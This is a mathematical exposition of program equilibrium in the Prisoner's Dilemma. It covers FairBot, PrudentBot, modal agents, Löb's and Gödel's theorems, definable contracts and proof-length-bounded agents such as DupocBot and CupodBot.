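FairBot₁ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₂ cooperates, and FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates. Two programs that simulate each other regress endlessly because each has to wait for the other to finish. FairBot avoids this regress because it never runs its opponent. It checks whether texts are correct proofs, which depends only on the rules of PA. The proof of "A and B" is a finite text that exists whether or not anyone has started either program. It begins with what each program's code prescribes if a proof exists, so it does not assume that either program cooperates.

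The four steps above establish that PA proves A, so □A is true and FairBot₂ cooperates. This rules out mutual defection, which may seem just as plausible. If both programs defect, then "A and B" is false, so a sound proof system does not prove it, and without a proof both programs defect as their code prescribes. Mutual defection does satisfy A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A if □A and □B are assumed to be false, but whether PA proves A is a fact about PA that cannot simply be assumed.

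The decision trees of Van der Hoek and colleagues have no provability operator (the box). If two players each cooperate exactly when the other does, the trees therefore need a separate rule to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. FairBot needs no such rule, because it requires a proof that its opponent cooperates, and Löb's theorem determines whether that proof exists.

A similar confusion arose in the discussion below *AI cooperation in practice*. One commenter argued that the two programs in the harder puzzle had to cooperate because no other result was consistent. Cousin it replied that the commenter was confusing truth with provability. If both programs defected, they would take the same action, but they would not necessarily be able to prove that they did.

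Löb's theorem can be used to prove mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues trace the difference to the fact that FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Consider the reversed program "defect if PA proves that the opponent defects; otherwise cooperate". Let A and B now be the statements that the first and second programs defect. The same equivalences hold, and the same four steps prove that both programs defect. Two players who submitted this seemingly generous program would get 0 each.

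### Exploitation and needless cooperation

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then the opponent cooperates whenever FairBot does, so FairBot is unexploitable. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, makes the slightly weaker assumption that whatever PA proves about the outputs of the programs in question is true.

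If an opponent always halts, the consistency of PA is enough to ensure that FairBot doesn't cooperate while the opponent defects. When such an opponent defects against FairBot, PA can prove this by following the computation to its end, so a proof that the opponent cooperates would make PA inconsistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and FairBot would cooperate with every program, including one that always defects.

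A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. Suppose a player submits a different program against FairBot. If that program defects, the player gets at most 0, because FairBot defects too. If it cooperates, the player gets 2 if PA proves that it cooperates and −1 otherwise. No deviation therefore earns more than the 2 the player gets by submitting FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) checks this for Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in general.

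Some deviations, however, do not lower the deviating player's payoff. CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, earns 2 against FairBot, since there is a very short proof in PA that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot also earns 2, but it could safely have defected and earned 3, as E does. In a population of only FairBots and CooperateBots, everyone earns 2, so CooperateBots can become common, and a program that always defects can then exploit them.

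Barasz and colleagues do not regard FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue, even though it repays cooperation with cooperation. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect his friends. The virus could have mutated and made him ill enough for hospital, where it would have had a small chance of causing a large outbreak, but it did not. With suitable payoffs, he and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Nobody would conclude that he ought to return the favour by spreading the virus.

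The example works because the virus does not respond to any prediction of what its host will do. Barasz and colleagues accept that a virus able to predict its host, and to mutate accordingly, might be worth negotiating with, and that the payoffs would change for someone who cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends. The argument is therefore strongest when the "opponent" is hardly an agent at all. When two players each choose a program, the only objection to FairBot is that it gives up 1 whenever it meets an unconditional cooperator.

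### Modal agents

FairBot belongs to a class of players that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent chooses its action based only on what PA proves about its opponent's actions, either against the agent itself or against certain simpler modal agents. Its rule is a formula in which every statement about the opponent's action must appear inside a box. If p is the statement that the opponent cooperates with the agent, FairBot's formula is □p. CooperateBot's formula is "true", and the formula for DefectBot, which always defects, is "false".

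Modal agents respond to an opponent's behaviour rather than the wording of its source code. If PA proves that two opponents return the same action on every input, a modal agent treats them alike, because its action depends only on what PA proves about its opponent, and PA proves the same things about both. The agent does not need to recognise that the two behave alike, which no program can do in general. E can treat two such opponents differently when their source code differs, so E is not a modal agent.

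This holds only when modal agents meet each other. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. JustBot behaves like FairBot on every input, but a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text exploits it. JustBot cooperates with this program, which defects because JustBot's text differs from FairBot's. No modal agent can exploit JustBot this way, since none can tell it apart from FairBot.

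Barasz and colleagues also use this framework to explain why FairBot's needless cooperation with CooperateBot is hard to fix. Suppose that a modal agent X's action depends only on how the opponent acts against X, and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X's formula therefore gives the same result for both opponents, so X also cooperates with CooperateBot. To distinguish them, an agent has to check how the opponent acts against some third program, as PrudentBot does by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

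### Computing a match

One can work out what two modal agents do without searching through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues use provability logic, the logic of the box, in which a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the agents' two formulas together determine a single outcome. No other feature of the code affects that outcome. LaVictoire and colleagues mention a Haskell program that calculates such matches efficiently.

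One can also work out a match by hand using levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □P is true if P is true at every lower level. Every boxed sentence is true at level 0 because there are no lower levels.

Suppose that FairBot meets a program called Contrary, which cooperates *unless* PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that Contrary cooperates. The two programs' rules are then A ↔ □B and B ↔ not □A, where □ means "PA proves that".

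| Level | □A | □B | A: FairBot cooperates | B: Contrary cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | false | true |

At level 1, □B is false because B is false at level 0, so FairBot defects. □A is still true because A is true at level 0, so Contrary also defects. At level 2, □A is false because A is false at level 1, so Contrary cooperates. All later levels are the same as level 2. FairBot therefore gets 3 and Contrary gets −1. FairBot defects even though Contrary cooperates, because PA does not prove that Contrary cooperates.

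The calculation always ends. As the levels rise, a boxed sentence □P can change from true to false but not back, because a level where P is false is below all later levels. Each boxed sentence therefore changes at most once, and the two agents' formulas contain only finitely many of them. Once a level has the same boxed values as the one before, nothing changes at later levels.

Each level stands for a way in which PA could be unsound. At level 0, PA proves a contradiction. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, and the higher levels continue in the same way. If PA is sound, none of these is the case, and the agents take the actions that stay the same at all sufficiently high levels.

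The levels can also be read as rounds of a repeated game. *inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, another forum post, compares FairBot to an unforgiving player who defects forever once someone defects against him. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate at level 0, so neither ever starts defecting.

### Different rules with the same behaviour

The derivability conditions can also show that two rules which look different are the same, as with FairBot and CIMCIC. Oesterheld describes CIMCIC, a program by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, which cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". The rules look different because this conditional is weaker than "the opponent cooperates", which would seem to make CIMCIC cooperate more readily than FairBot.

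Let A be the statement that CIMCIC cooperates and B the statement that its opponent cooperates. CIMCIC's rule is then A ↔ □(A → B). Since A is equivalent to a boxed sentence, internal necessitation gives A → □A. So if CIMCIC cooperates, both □(A → B) and □A hold, and distribution yields □B. Conversely, a proof of B easily extends to a proof of A → B, so □B implies A. Therefore A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule.

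*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes a rule with one more box, A ↔ □(□A → B), and describes it as much easier to reason about than FairBot's. The same argument applies, because A also implies □□A, so this rule reduces to FairBot's. A follow-up post from July 2026, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, states this equivalence in its title. These equivalences ignore the length of proofs, so programs that limit their proof search may still behave differently.

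### Must both players use the same proof system?

One may object that this depends on both programs searching for proofs in PA. A player cannot choose which proof system his opponent's program uses, and he may have no reason to believe that the system proves only true statements. A commenter on *AI cooperation in practice* assumed that one program could infer from the other's code that it would cooperate only if both did. Cousin it objected that the program has no proof that its opponent's proof checker is correct.

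However, the derivation for two FairBots does not need such a proof. It uses the fact that FairBot₂ cooperates *if* its search succeeds, which follows from FairBot₂'s code whether or not its proof system is reliable.

The two programs can also search for proofs in different systems, FairBot₁ in S₁ and FairBot₂ in S₂. Barasz and colleagues show that both still cooperate if there is a system S to which Löb's theorem applies, such that S₁ and S₂ prove everything that S proves, and S proves that they do. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates. If S proves "A and B", then S₁ proves B and S₂ proves A, so both programs cooperate. S can carry out this reasoning, so S proves "if S proves 'A and B', then A and B". By Löb's theorem, S proves "A and B", and therefore S₁ and S₂ prove it too.

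The two proof systems may even contradict each other. One FairBot could use PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and the other could use PA with the added axiom that it is inconsistent. They still cooperate because both systems include PA. Cousin it instead counts a statement as proved only if both programs' systems prove it. This also works for systems that are not equivalent, if both are strong enough.

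A shared core guarantees cooperation between FairBots, but it does not protect a player whose own proof system is unsound. Suppose that a player's FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the opponent submits a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and cooperates if it finds one. The false axiom implies that the search succeeds, so FairBot proves that its opponent cooperates, and it cooperates too. The search actually never ends, which the rules treat as defection, so FairBot's author gets −1. A FairBot that used PA alone would have found no such proof and defected, and its author would have got 0.

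## True statements about the opponent that cannot be proved

The program Contrary cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. When FairBot met Contrary, Contrary cooperated but FairBot defected, because PA has no proof that Contrary cooperates. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that there must be true statements that PA cannot prove, and his two incompleteness theorems help to identify which facts about an opponent are among them.

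### Gödel's two theorems

Both theorems apply to any consistent proof system that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list.

- The first theorem states that there is an arithmetical sentence that the system neither proves nor disproves. (Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)
- The second theorem states that the system does not prove its own consistency.

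Two copies of Contrary illustrate the first theorem. Let A be the statement that Contrary cooperates with its copy. Contrary's rule gives A ↔ not □A, so A amounts to "PA does not prove this sentence", which is Gödel's own example. If PA proved A, it would also prove □A by necessitation, and therefore "not A", so it would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then, it does not prove A, so both copies cooperate and each gets 2. Since A is then true, PA does not disprove it either if PA is sound.

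Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let Con be the sentence "not □(0 = 1)", which means that PA proves no contradiction. If P is the sentence 0 = 1, then □P → P is equivalent to Con, because PA proves that 0 and 1 are different. If PA proved Con, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con.

### When the theorems matter

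Despite both theorems, FairBot can predict any opponent that halts, because PA can prove each step of the opponent's run, including the action it ends with. FairBot therefore cooperates with such an opponent exactly when the opponent cooperates with it.

Even when a program always halts, PA may fail to prove a statement about *all* its opponents. Take the program "defect if the opponent's text is a proof of 0 = 1 in PA; otherwise cooperate". It always halts because it only has to check one text, and it always cooperates if PA is consistent. PA proves that it cooperates with each particular opponent, but the general statement "it cooperates with every opponent" is equivalent to Con. FairBot does not need the general statement. Barasz and colleagues mention a more demanding program that does need a general statement, because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent is unexploitable,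 which is a claim about every program the opponent could meet. They let this proof assume that some other proof system is consistent.

For a single match, unprovable truths arise when an action depends on an unlimited search finding nothing. A successful search ends after finitely many steps, which PA can verify, but no finite number of steps shows that a search will never succeed. In fact, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove "P has no proof" for any sentence P. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, so "P has no proof" implies that PA is consistent. If PA proved that P has no proof, it would therefore also prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

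It follows that PA never proves that FairBot defects, whatever its opponent, because FairBot defects only when its search finds nothing.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program whose payoff depends on how its programmer writes a test. The program searches for a proof that its opponent's text is that of one particular program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. If the search is unlimited and the particular program is not FairBot, it cooperates with FairBot, but only because its search finds nothing, so PA does not prove that it cooperates. FairBot therefore defects, and the programmer gets −1. If the programmer had compared the two texts symbol by symbol instead, the program would have taken the same actions, but each run would have been a finite calculation. FairBot would then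 have cooperated, and the programmer would have got 2.

### FairBot against DefectBot

The simplest unprovable truth about FairBot is that it defects against DefectBot. The derivation has three steps:

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so within PA the sentence "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to 0 = 1.
2. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves that sentence, so PA proves "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot ↔ □(0 = 1)".
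3. PA therefore proves "FairBot defects against DefectBot ↔ Con".

If PA is consistent, FairBot defects, but PA cannot prove it.

No one expects a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can rule out such proofs up to any given length. Duclaux and colleagues note that, for each number n, their own version of PA proves that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because this is a finite check. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns the single statement that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction.

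The missing proof does not affect the match itself, in which FairBot and DefectBot both defect and each gets 0. It matters to a third program that checks how FairBot would treat DefectBot before deciding whether to cooperate with FairBot.

### PrudentBot

PrudentBot is such a program. Barasz and colleagues designed it to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot, which FairBot needlessly rewards:

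*If PA proves that the opponent cooperates with me, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom Con, which states that PA is consistent. The second check distinguishes opponents that cooperate conditionally from those that cooperate with anyone.

Suppose first that a programmer ran both checks in PA. Against FairBot, the second check would look for a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA has no such proof, so this version would defect against FairBot, and FairBot would defect in return. It would also defect against its own copy, because PA cannot prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. That defection, too, depends on finding no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

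PA+1 can prove in one step that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which PA cannot prove. PA proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot if Con holds, and Con is an axiom of PA+1. PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, because PrudentBot would cooperate only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and then PA would be inconsistent.

With the second check settled, Löb's theorem does the rest. Let A be the statement that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, and B the statement that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. PA proves not only that Con implies FairBot's defection against DefectBot, but also, by necessitation, that this implication has a proof. It therefore proves that PrudentBot's second check succeeds, which leaves

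A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

These are the equivalences for two FairBots, so both programs cooperate. Two PrudentBots satisfy them as well.

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first check succeeds and its second fails, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and a sound system cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the program named at the top of the column.

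| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot with both checks in PA | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| DefectBot | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The stronger system does not make PrudentBot easier to exploit, because PrudentBot still needs a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it. An error in the second check could at worst make PrudentBot cooperate with an opponent that also cooperates.

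Two PrudentBots are in equilibrium, since a player who deviates gets at most 2. Unlike FairBots, they prevent unconditional cooperators from gradually spreading, because CooperateBot earns −1 against PrudentBot.

A programmer could also solve the problem by adding the line "if the opponent's text is DefectBot's, defect" to FairBot. PA would then prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so even the version of PrudentBot with both checks in PA would cooperate with FairBot. But this works only if FairBot's programmer anticipates the test and uses the same text for DefectBot as PrudentBot does, whereas PrudentBot's use of PA+1 requires nothing of the opponent's programmer.

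PrudentBot is not the best reply to every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, and PrudentBot gets 0. No program can be the best reply to every opponent, because for any program X someone can write another that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues do not expect programs like TrollBot to arise naturally.

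### FairBot against a trusting program

In PrudentBot's case, the missing proof concerned a match that was never played. It can also concern the opponent's action in the match itself. Suppose that FairBot meets this program:

*If PA proves that the opponent defects against me, defect; otherwise cooperate.*

The reversed version of FairBot is trusting in that it cooperates by default, but two copies of it defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues call its length-limited form CupodBot, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection".

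Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the trusting program cooperates. Their rules are

A ↔ □B and B ↔ not □(not A).

The trusting program defects only if PA proves that FairBot defects. But PA never proves that FairBot defects against anyone, so the trusting program cooperates.

FairBot would cooperate if PA proved B, the statement that the trusting program cooperates. But the trusting program cooperates only because a certain sentence has no proof in PA, and PA never proves that a sentence has no proof. PA therefore does not prove B, and FairBot defects. FairBot's author gets 3 and the trusting program's author gets −1.

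The level method gives the same result. At level 0 every boxed sentence is true, so FairBot cooperates and the trusting program defects. At level 1, □B is false because B is false at level 0, and □(not A) is false because A is true there. So FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates at level 1 and every later level.

Each program finds no proof and takes its default action, and the defaults differ, though neither program is designed to exploit the other. PrudentBot does as well as FairBot here. PA proves that the trusting program defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot passes its second check, but it fails the first for the same reason as FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the outcome is also the same when both programs have the same limit on proof length, whatever that limit is.

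### Stronger proof systems

Since PA+1 repaired PrudentBot's second check, an obvious remedy is to let FairBot search for proofs in PA+1 too. FairBot remains unexploitable if PA is sound, because the added axiom is then true.

This change does produce cooperation against the trusting program. PA can formalize the proof of the second incompleteness theorem, so it proves "if Con, then the trusting program cooperates". PA+1 therefore proves that the trusting program cooperates, and FairBot cooperates too. But FairBot's author now gets 2 instead of 3, so only the other player benefits from the stronger proof system.

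If the trusting program uses PA+1 and FairBot uses only PA, they both defect. Suppose PA proves that the trusting program defects. Then, if PA is consistent, it does not also prove that the program cooperates, so FairBot defects. PA+1 proves this, which leads the trusting program to defect. Thus a proof that the trusting program defects would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem PA contains such a proof. When both use PA+1, the result is the same as when both use PA:

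| FairBot searches in | The trusting program searches in | FairBot | Trusting program | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | defects | cooperates | 3, −1 |
| PA+1 | PA | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 |
| PA | PA+1 | defects | defects | 0, 0 |
| PA+1 | PA+1 | defects | cooperates | 3, −1 |

A stronger FairBot can also lose a partner that the weaker one cooperates with. A FairBot that searches in PA+1 defects against DefectBot only if PA+1 is consistent. By the second theorem, PA+1 does not prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot's second check fails. PrudentBot therefore defects, the stronger FairBot defects too, and both players get 0 instead of 2. Running the second check in PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, would restore cooperation. Barasz and colleagues note that moving this check to a much stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without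 making it less safe.

The same step leads from PA+2 to PA+3 and so on. Each system proves the consistency of the one before it but not its own. Some facts about programs take a stronger system to prove than others. PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, but it takes PA+2 to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, because that defection depends on PA+1 proving nothing false about CooperateBot.

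Barasz and colleagues use a family of programs called WaitFairBot to show that no level is high enough for every opponent. For each number K, the program's rule is:

*If PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with me, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

PA+0 is PA itself. If PA is sound, every PA+K is consistent, so the first condition is always true, but adding it to FairBot's rule changes what an opponent can prove. WaitFairBot cooperates only if PA+K is consistent, so a proof in PA+K that it cooperates would also prove that PA+K is consistent. No such proof exists. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K, or in a weaker system, therefore defects against WaitFairBot, which defects in return. Two copies of WaitFairBot defect against each other for the same reason.

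A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) can use the consistency of PA+K as an axiom. Against WaitFairBot with parameter K, each program's cooperation then depends only on a proof that the other cooperates, so Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation. But this FairBot fails against the WaitFairBot with the next higher K. According to Barasz and colleagues, every modal agent that defects against DefectBot does not achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

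Combining all these systems into one, called PA+ω, does not end the regress either, since PA+ω does not prove its own consistency. A program can make its action depend on whether PA+ω is consistent, and then no PA+n proves which action it takes.

A system can include the general principle that whatever a weaker system proves is true, but it cannot include this principle for itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved "whatever this system proves is true" for every sentence would prove every sentence. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, which such a system would prove even if it were false.

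### Conditioning on truth instead of proof

All these difficulties arise because FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. A hypothetical player V cooperates exactly when its opponent does, whether or not anyone can prove what the opponent does. V defects against DefectBot, and PA proves this without assuming its own consistency, because PA proves that DefectBot defects. Against FairBot, V cooperates exactly when FairBot does, which is exactly when PA proves that V cooperates, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate.

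Against the trusting program, however, V does worse than FairBot. The trusting program defects exactly when PA proves that V defects, and V defects exactly when the trusting program defects. Löb's theorem then gives a proof that V defects. Both programs therefore defect and their authors get 0, whereas FairBot's author got 3.

V also shares a problem with the decision trees, whose conditions refer directly to the opponent's action. The rules may allow several outcomes, as when V meets V, or none.

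Economists face the same problem with contracts that refer to other people's contracts. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) studies games in which each player's contract makes his action depend on the others' contracts. Contracts that refer directly to actions can be ambiguous or contradictory (Peters and Szentes, 2009, a working version of the article). For example, two firms might each promise to charge strictly less than the other.

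Peters and Szentes therefore let a contract refer to the Gödel number of the other contract's text. A contract is definable if an arithmetical formula specifies its action for each such number. For example, let x be the number of the opponent's contract, and let y = 0 mean cooperation and y = 1 defection. The formula

(y = 0 or y = 1) and there is a z such that 2z = x + y

is true for y = 0 if x is even and for y = 1 if x is odd. The contract thus cooperates with even numbers and defects against odd ones.

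A definable contract's action depends on whether its formula is true, even if no one can prove it. Every formula is either true or false once its variables have values, so the contract has an action for every opponent. This avoids the problem of programs that do not halt. Peters and Szentes considered it arbitrary to admit only halting programs, and enlarged the set of permitted contracts instead.

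Against ordinary programs, V is a definable contract. Its formula is true if the opponent's program, given V's text, stops after some finite number of steps and cooperates. But whether the formula is true can depend on whether an arbitrary calculation halts. Evaluating it in every case would solve the halting problem, so no computer can carry out this contract against all programs.

If the opponent may also submit any definable contract, V cannot be defined even by an arithmetical formula. V would have to evaluate every such contract, including "cooperate if P is true; otherwise defect" for any arithmetical sentence P, so a formula for V would also define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula is true of exactly the Gödel numbers of the true arithmetical sentences. If such a formula existed, the diagonal lemma would produce a sentence equivalent to "this sentence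 is not true", which could be neither true nor false.

The same argument shows that no formula can recognise every contract equivalent to "always cooperate". The contract "cooperate if P is true; otherwise defect" represents the same function as "always cooperate" exactly when P is true, so a formula that recognised every such equivalent would again define truth. This limits a claim by Peters and Szentes. They note that a Turing machine cannot recognise every machine that computes the same function as itself, and suggest that definable contracts avoid this problem. They say that a contract could cooperate with any contract that represents the same function as a given one, however it is worded, and that such a contract is obviously definable.

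The test is definable if the rules limit how often the opponent's formula may alternate between "for every number" and "there is a number". The formula for the test then needs more alternations than the formulas the test covers, so the test does not cover its own formula. As with PA+1 and PA+2, each level can handle the levels below it.

Peters and Szentes do not need such a test for their main result with complete information. This result is a folk theorem for outcomes that give each player at least his minimax value, computed without randomisation. Their equilibrium contracts check whether the other contracts have the expected Gödel numbers. A computer can make this check, but the contracts are as sensitive to wording as Tennenholtz's equality program.

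Critch describes the players of Peters and Szentes and the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues as non-computable in a similar way, but they differ in what a computer can establish. A computer can find any proof that FairBot needs. A definable contract may instead cooperate only if the opponent's program halts on *every* input. No finite amount of running the program can confirm that it does, and if it doesn't, waiting for it to stop may never reveal that either.

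## Limits on how long a program may reason

DupocBot follows FairBot's rule but limits its search to a proof budget k, the greatest proof length that it considers:

*If S has a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates with me, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

Let S be the proof system in which the programs search for proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA). Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, named DupocBot after its rule, "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". CupodBot, the trusting program with a limit on proof length, cooperates unless S has a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent defects against it. Both programs always halt, because only finitely many texts have at most k symbols. A program that has tried them all without finding a proof takes its default action.

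### Small and large budgets

No proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 symbols, so CupodBot with a budget of 10 cooperates with DefectBot, and CupodBot's author gets −1. With a budget of a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects. Critch and colleagues use this example to show that the budget can determine the outcome. The budget also determines how the two programs treat their own copies. In the table, the first number is the payoff of the program named first.

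| Match | Budget too small for any proof | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and its copy | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| CupodBot and its copy | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| DupocBot and CooperateBot | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |
| CupodBot and DefectBot | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Two CupodBots cooperate as long as they can prove nothing about each other, and defect once their reasoning budget is large enough. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions with internal rules like CupodBot's should replace them with rules like DupocBot's before letting others inspect them.

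A larger budget can also lower a program's payoff. DupocBot gets 3 against CooperateBot if it cannot prove that CooperateBot cooperates, but only 2 if it can. Still, like FairBot, DupocBot is unexploitable if S is sound, whatever its budget.

### Löb's theorem with a count of symbols

Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether two DupocBots would cooperate, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. When he and his colleagues later asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% predicted defection. The k-symbol limit on proofs seems to strengthen the case for defection, because DupocBot would apparently have to prove that its copy proves that the original proves, and so on, and an endless regress cannot fit within that limit.

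Yet a short proof exists. Critch derived it from a version of Löb's theorem that counts symbols. Let P(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy", and let □ₖP(k) mean that P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. The theorem is then:

*If S proves □ₖP(k) → P(k) for all sufficiently large k, then S proves P(k) for all sufficiently large k.*

The theorem also holds if a smaller budget, such as k/2, replaces k in the box, as long as that budget grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k.

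Unlike the original theorem, which concerns a single sentence, this one concerns a statement for every k. S can prove such a statement for all k at once, in a proof of fixed length, and then substitute a particular number. The substitution adds only about log k symbols. Doubling k doubles the budget but adds only one binary digit to the number, so the proof fits once the budget is large enough.

Critch makes four assumptions about S:

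- S can express every computable function, so it can express what a program does.
- S can write the number k in about log k symbols, for example in binary.
- A proof can introduce abbreviations, so that it needs to spell out a long expression only once.
- If a statement has a proof of n symbols, S can prove that such a proof exists, using at most E(n) symbols. The function E measures the cost of checking a proof inside S.

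The second assumption matters because DupocBot's text contains its budget. In the traditional notation of PA, the number 5 is written SSSSS0, and any number k takes more than k symbols. If a proof about DupocBot had to write out the budget in this notation, that number alone would make the proof longer than the budget allows.

### The main steps of the proof

The proof follows the one for the original theorem but keeps track of lengths. It uses an intermediate length m, which must be much greater than log k, and E(m) must be much smaller than k. For example, m can be the square of log k. If k is 10¹², log k is about 40 in base 2 and m is about 1,600.

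By a version of the diagonal lemma for statements with a variable, there is a statement L(k) for which S proves

L(k) ↔ (□ₘL(k) → P(k)).

One proof establishes the equivalence for every k, so the equivalence for a particular k has a proof of about log k symbols. Now suppose L(k) has a proof of at most m symbols.

1. Joining that proof to the equivalence gives a proof of □ₘL(k) → P(k) with about m + log k symbols.
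2. S can check the proof of L(k), which gives a proof of □ₘL(k) with at most E(m) symbols.
3. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of P(k) with about m + E(m) + log k symbols. If k is large, this is less than k, so □ₖP(k) is true.
4. The assumption □ₖP(k) → P(k) then gives P(k).

S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □ₘL(k) → P(k) for all large k. By the equivalence, it also proves L(k) for all large k. This proof has a fixed length, so for a particular k, L(k) has a proof of length proportional to log k, which is less than m when k is large. The supposition is therefore true, S can prove it, and P(k) follows.

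The code of two DupocBots with the same budget satisfies the theorem's assumption. If S has a proof of at most k symbols that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, both programs find it and cooperate. S therefore proves □ₖP(k) → P(k), and by the theorem the programs cooperate if k is large enough. Like a pair of FairBots, they then form a program equilibrium.

The argument doesn't require the exact function E, but E affects how large k must be. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof systems, and the 2022 paper assumes that it is. Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound for a specific system, in which E(n) grows at most like a polynomial of degree 16. This still suffices, because the argument involves checking only very short proofs. But if m = (log k)², then m¹⁶ falls below k only when k exceeds about 10⁷⁷. This threshold reflects a limit of the estimate, and the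 programs may cooperate with much smaller budgets. Critch and colleagues list calculating the necessary proof lengths as an open problem.

### Different budgets and different designs

A program with a fixed budget can face an opponent that is too long for it to reason about. Suppose one DupocBot has a budget of 1,000 symbols and another has a budget that takes 2,000 binary digits to write. A proof that has to include the second program's budget in full would exceed the first program's budget.

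Critch therefore lets the limit on proof length grow with the length of the opponent's text. A program with parameter k is "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever the opponent's cooperation can be proved in at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's text and G is an increasing function. Critch proved that any two G-fair programs cooperate once both parameters are large enough, even if the parameters and the rest of the code differ. For this result, G must grow slightly faster than in proportion to ℓ if the work of checking a proof is proportional to the proof's length.

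Programs that randomise can cooperate in the same way. Critch and colleagues describe one that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is 0.9, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time. If their random draws are independent, they both cooperate 81% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.8.

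### Limits on computing time

A proof budget limits the length of a proof but not the time needed to find it. Critch and colleagues let their programs try all texts in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in k. They point out that the order does not affect the outcome. If both DupocBots tried the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Another of the paper's open problems is whether two differently written DupocBots could find such a proof on an ordinary computer. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two copies of the same DupocBot could.

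In Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009), payoffs shrink as programs compute for longer. Suppose each million steps reduces a payoff by 1%, and two programs would get 2 each for cooperating immediately. If they cooperate after a million steps, they get 1.98 each, but after 100 million steps they get about 0.73. A slow program may therefore be a poor choice even if it would recognise more opponents as cooperative.

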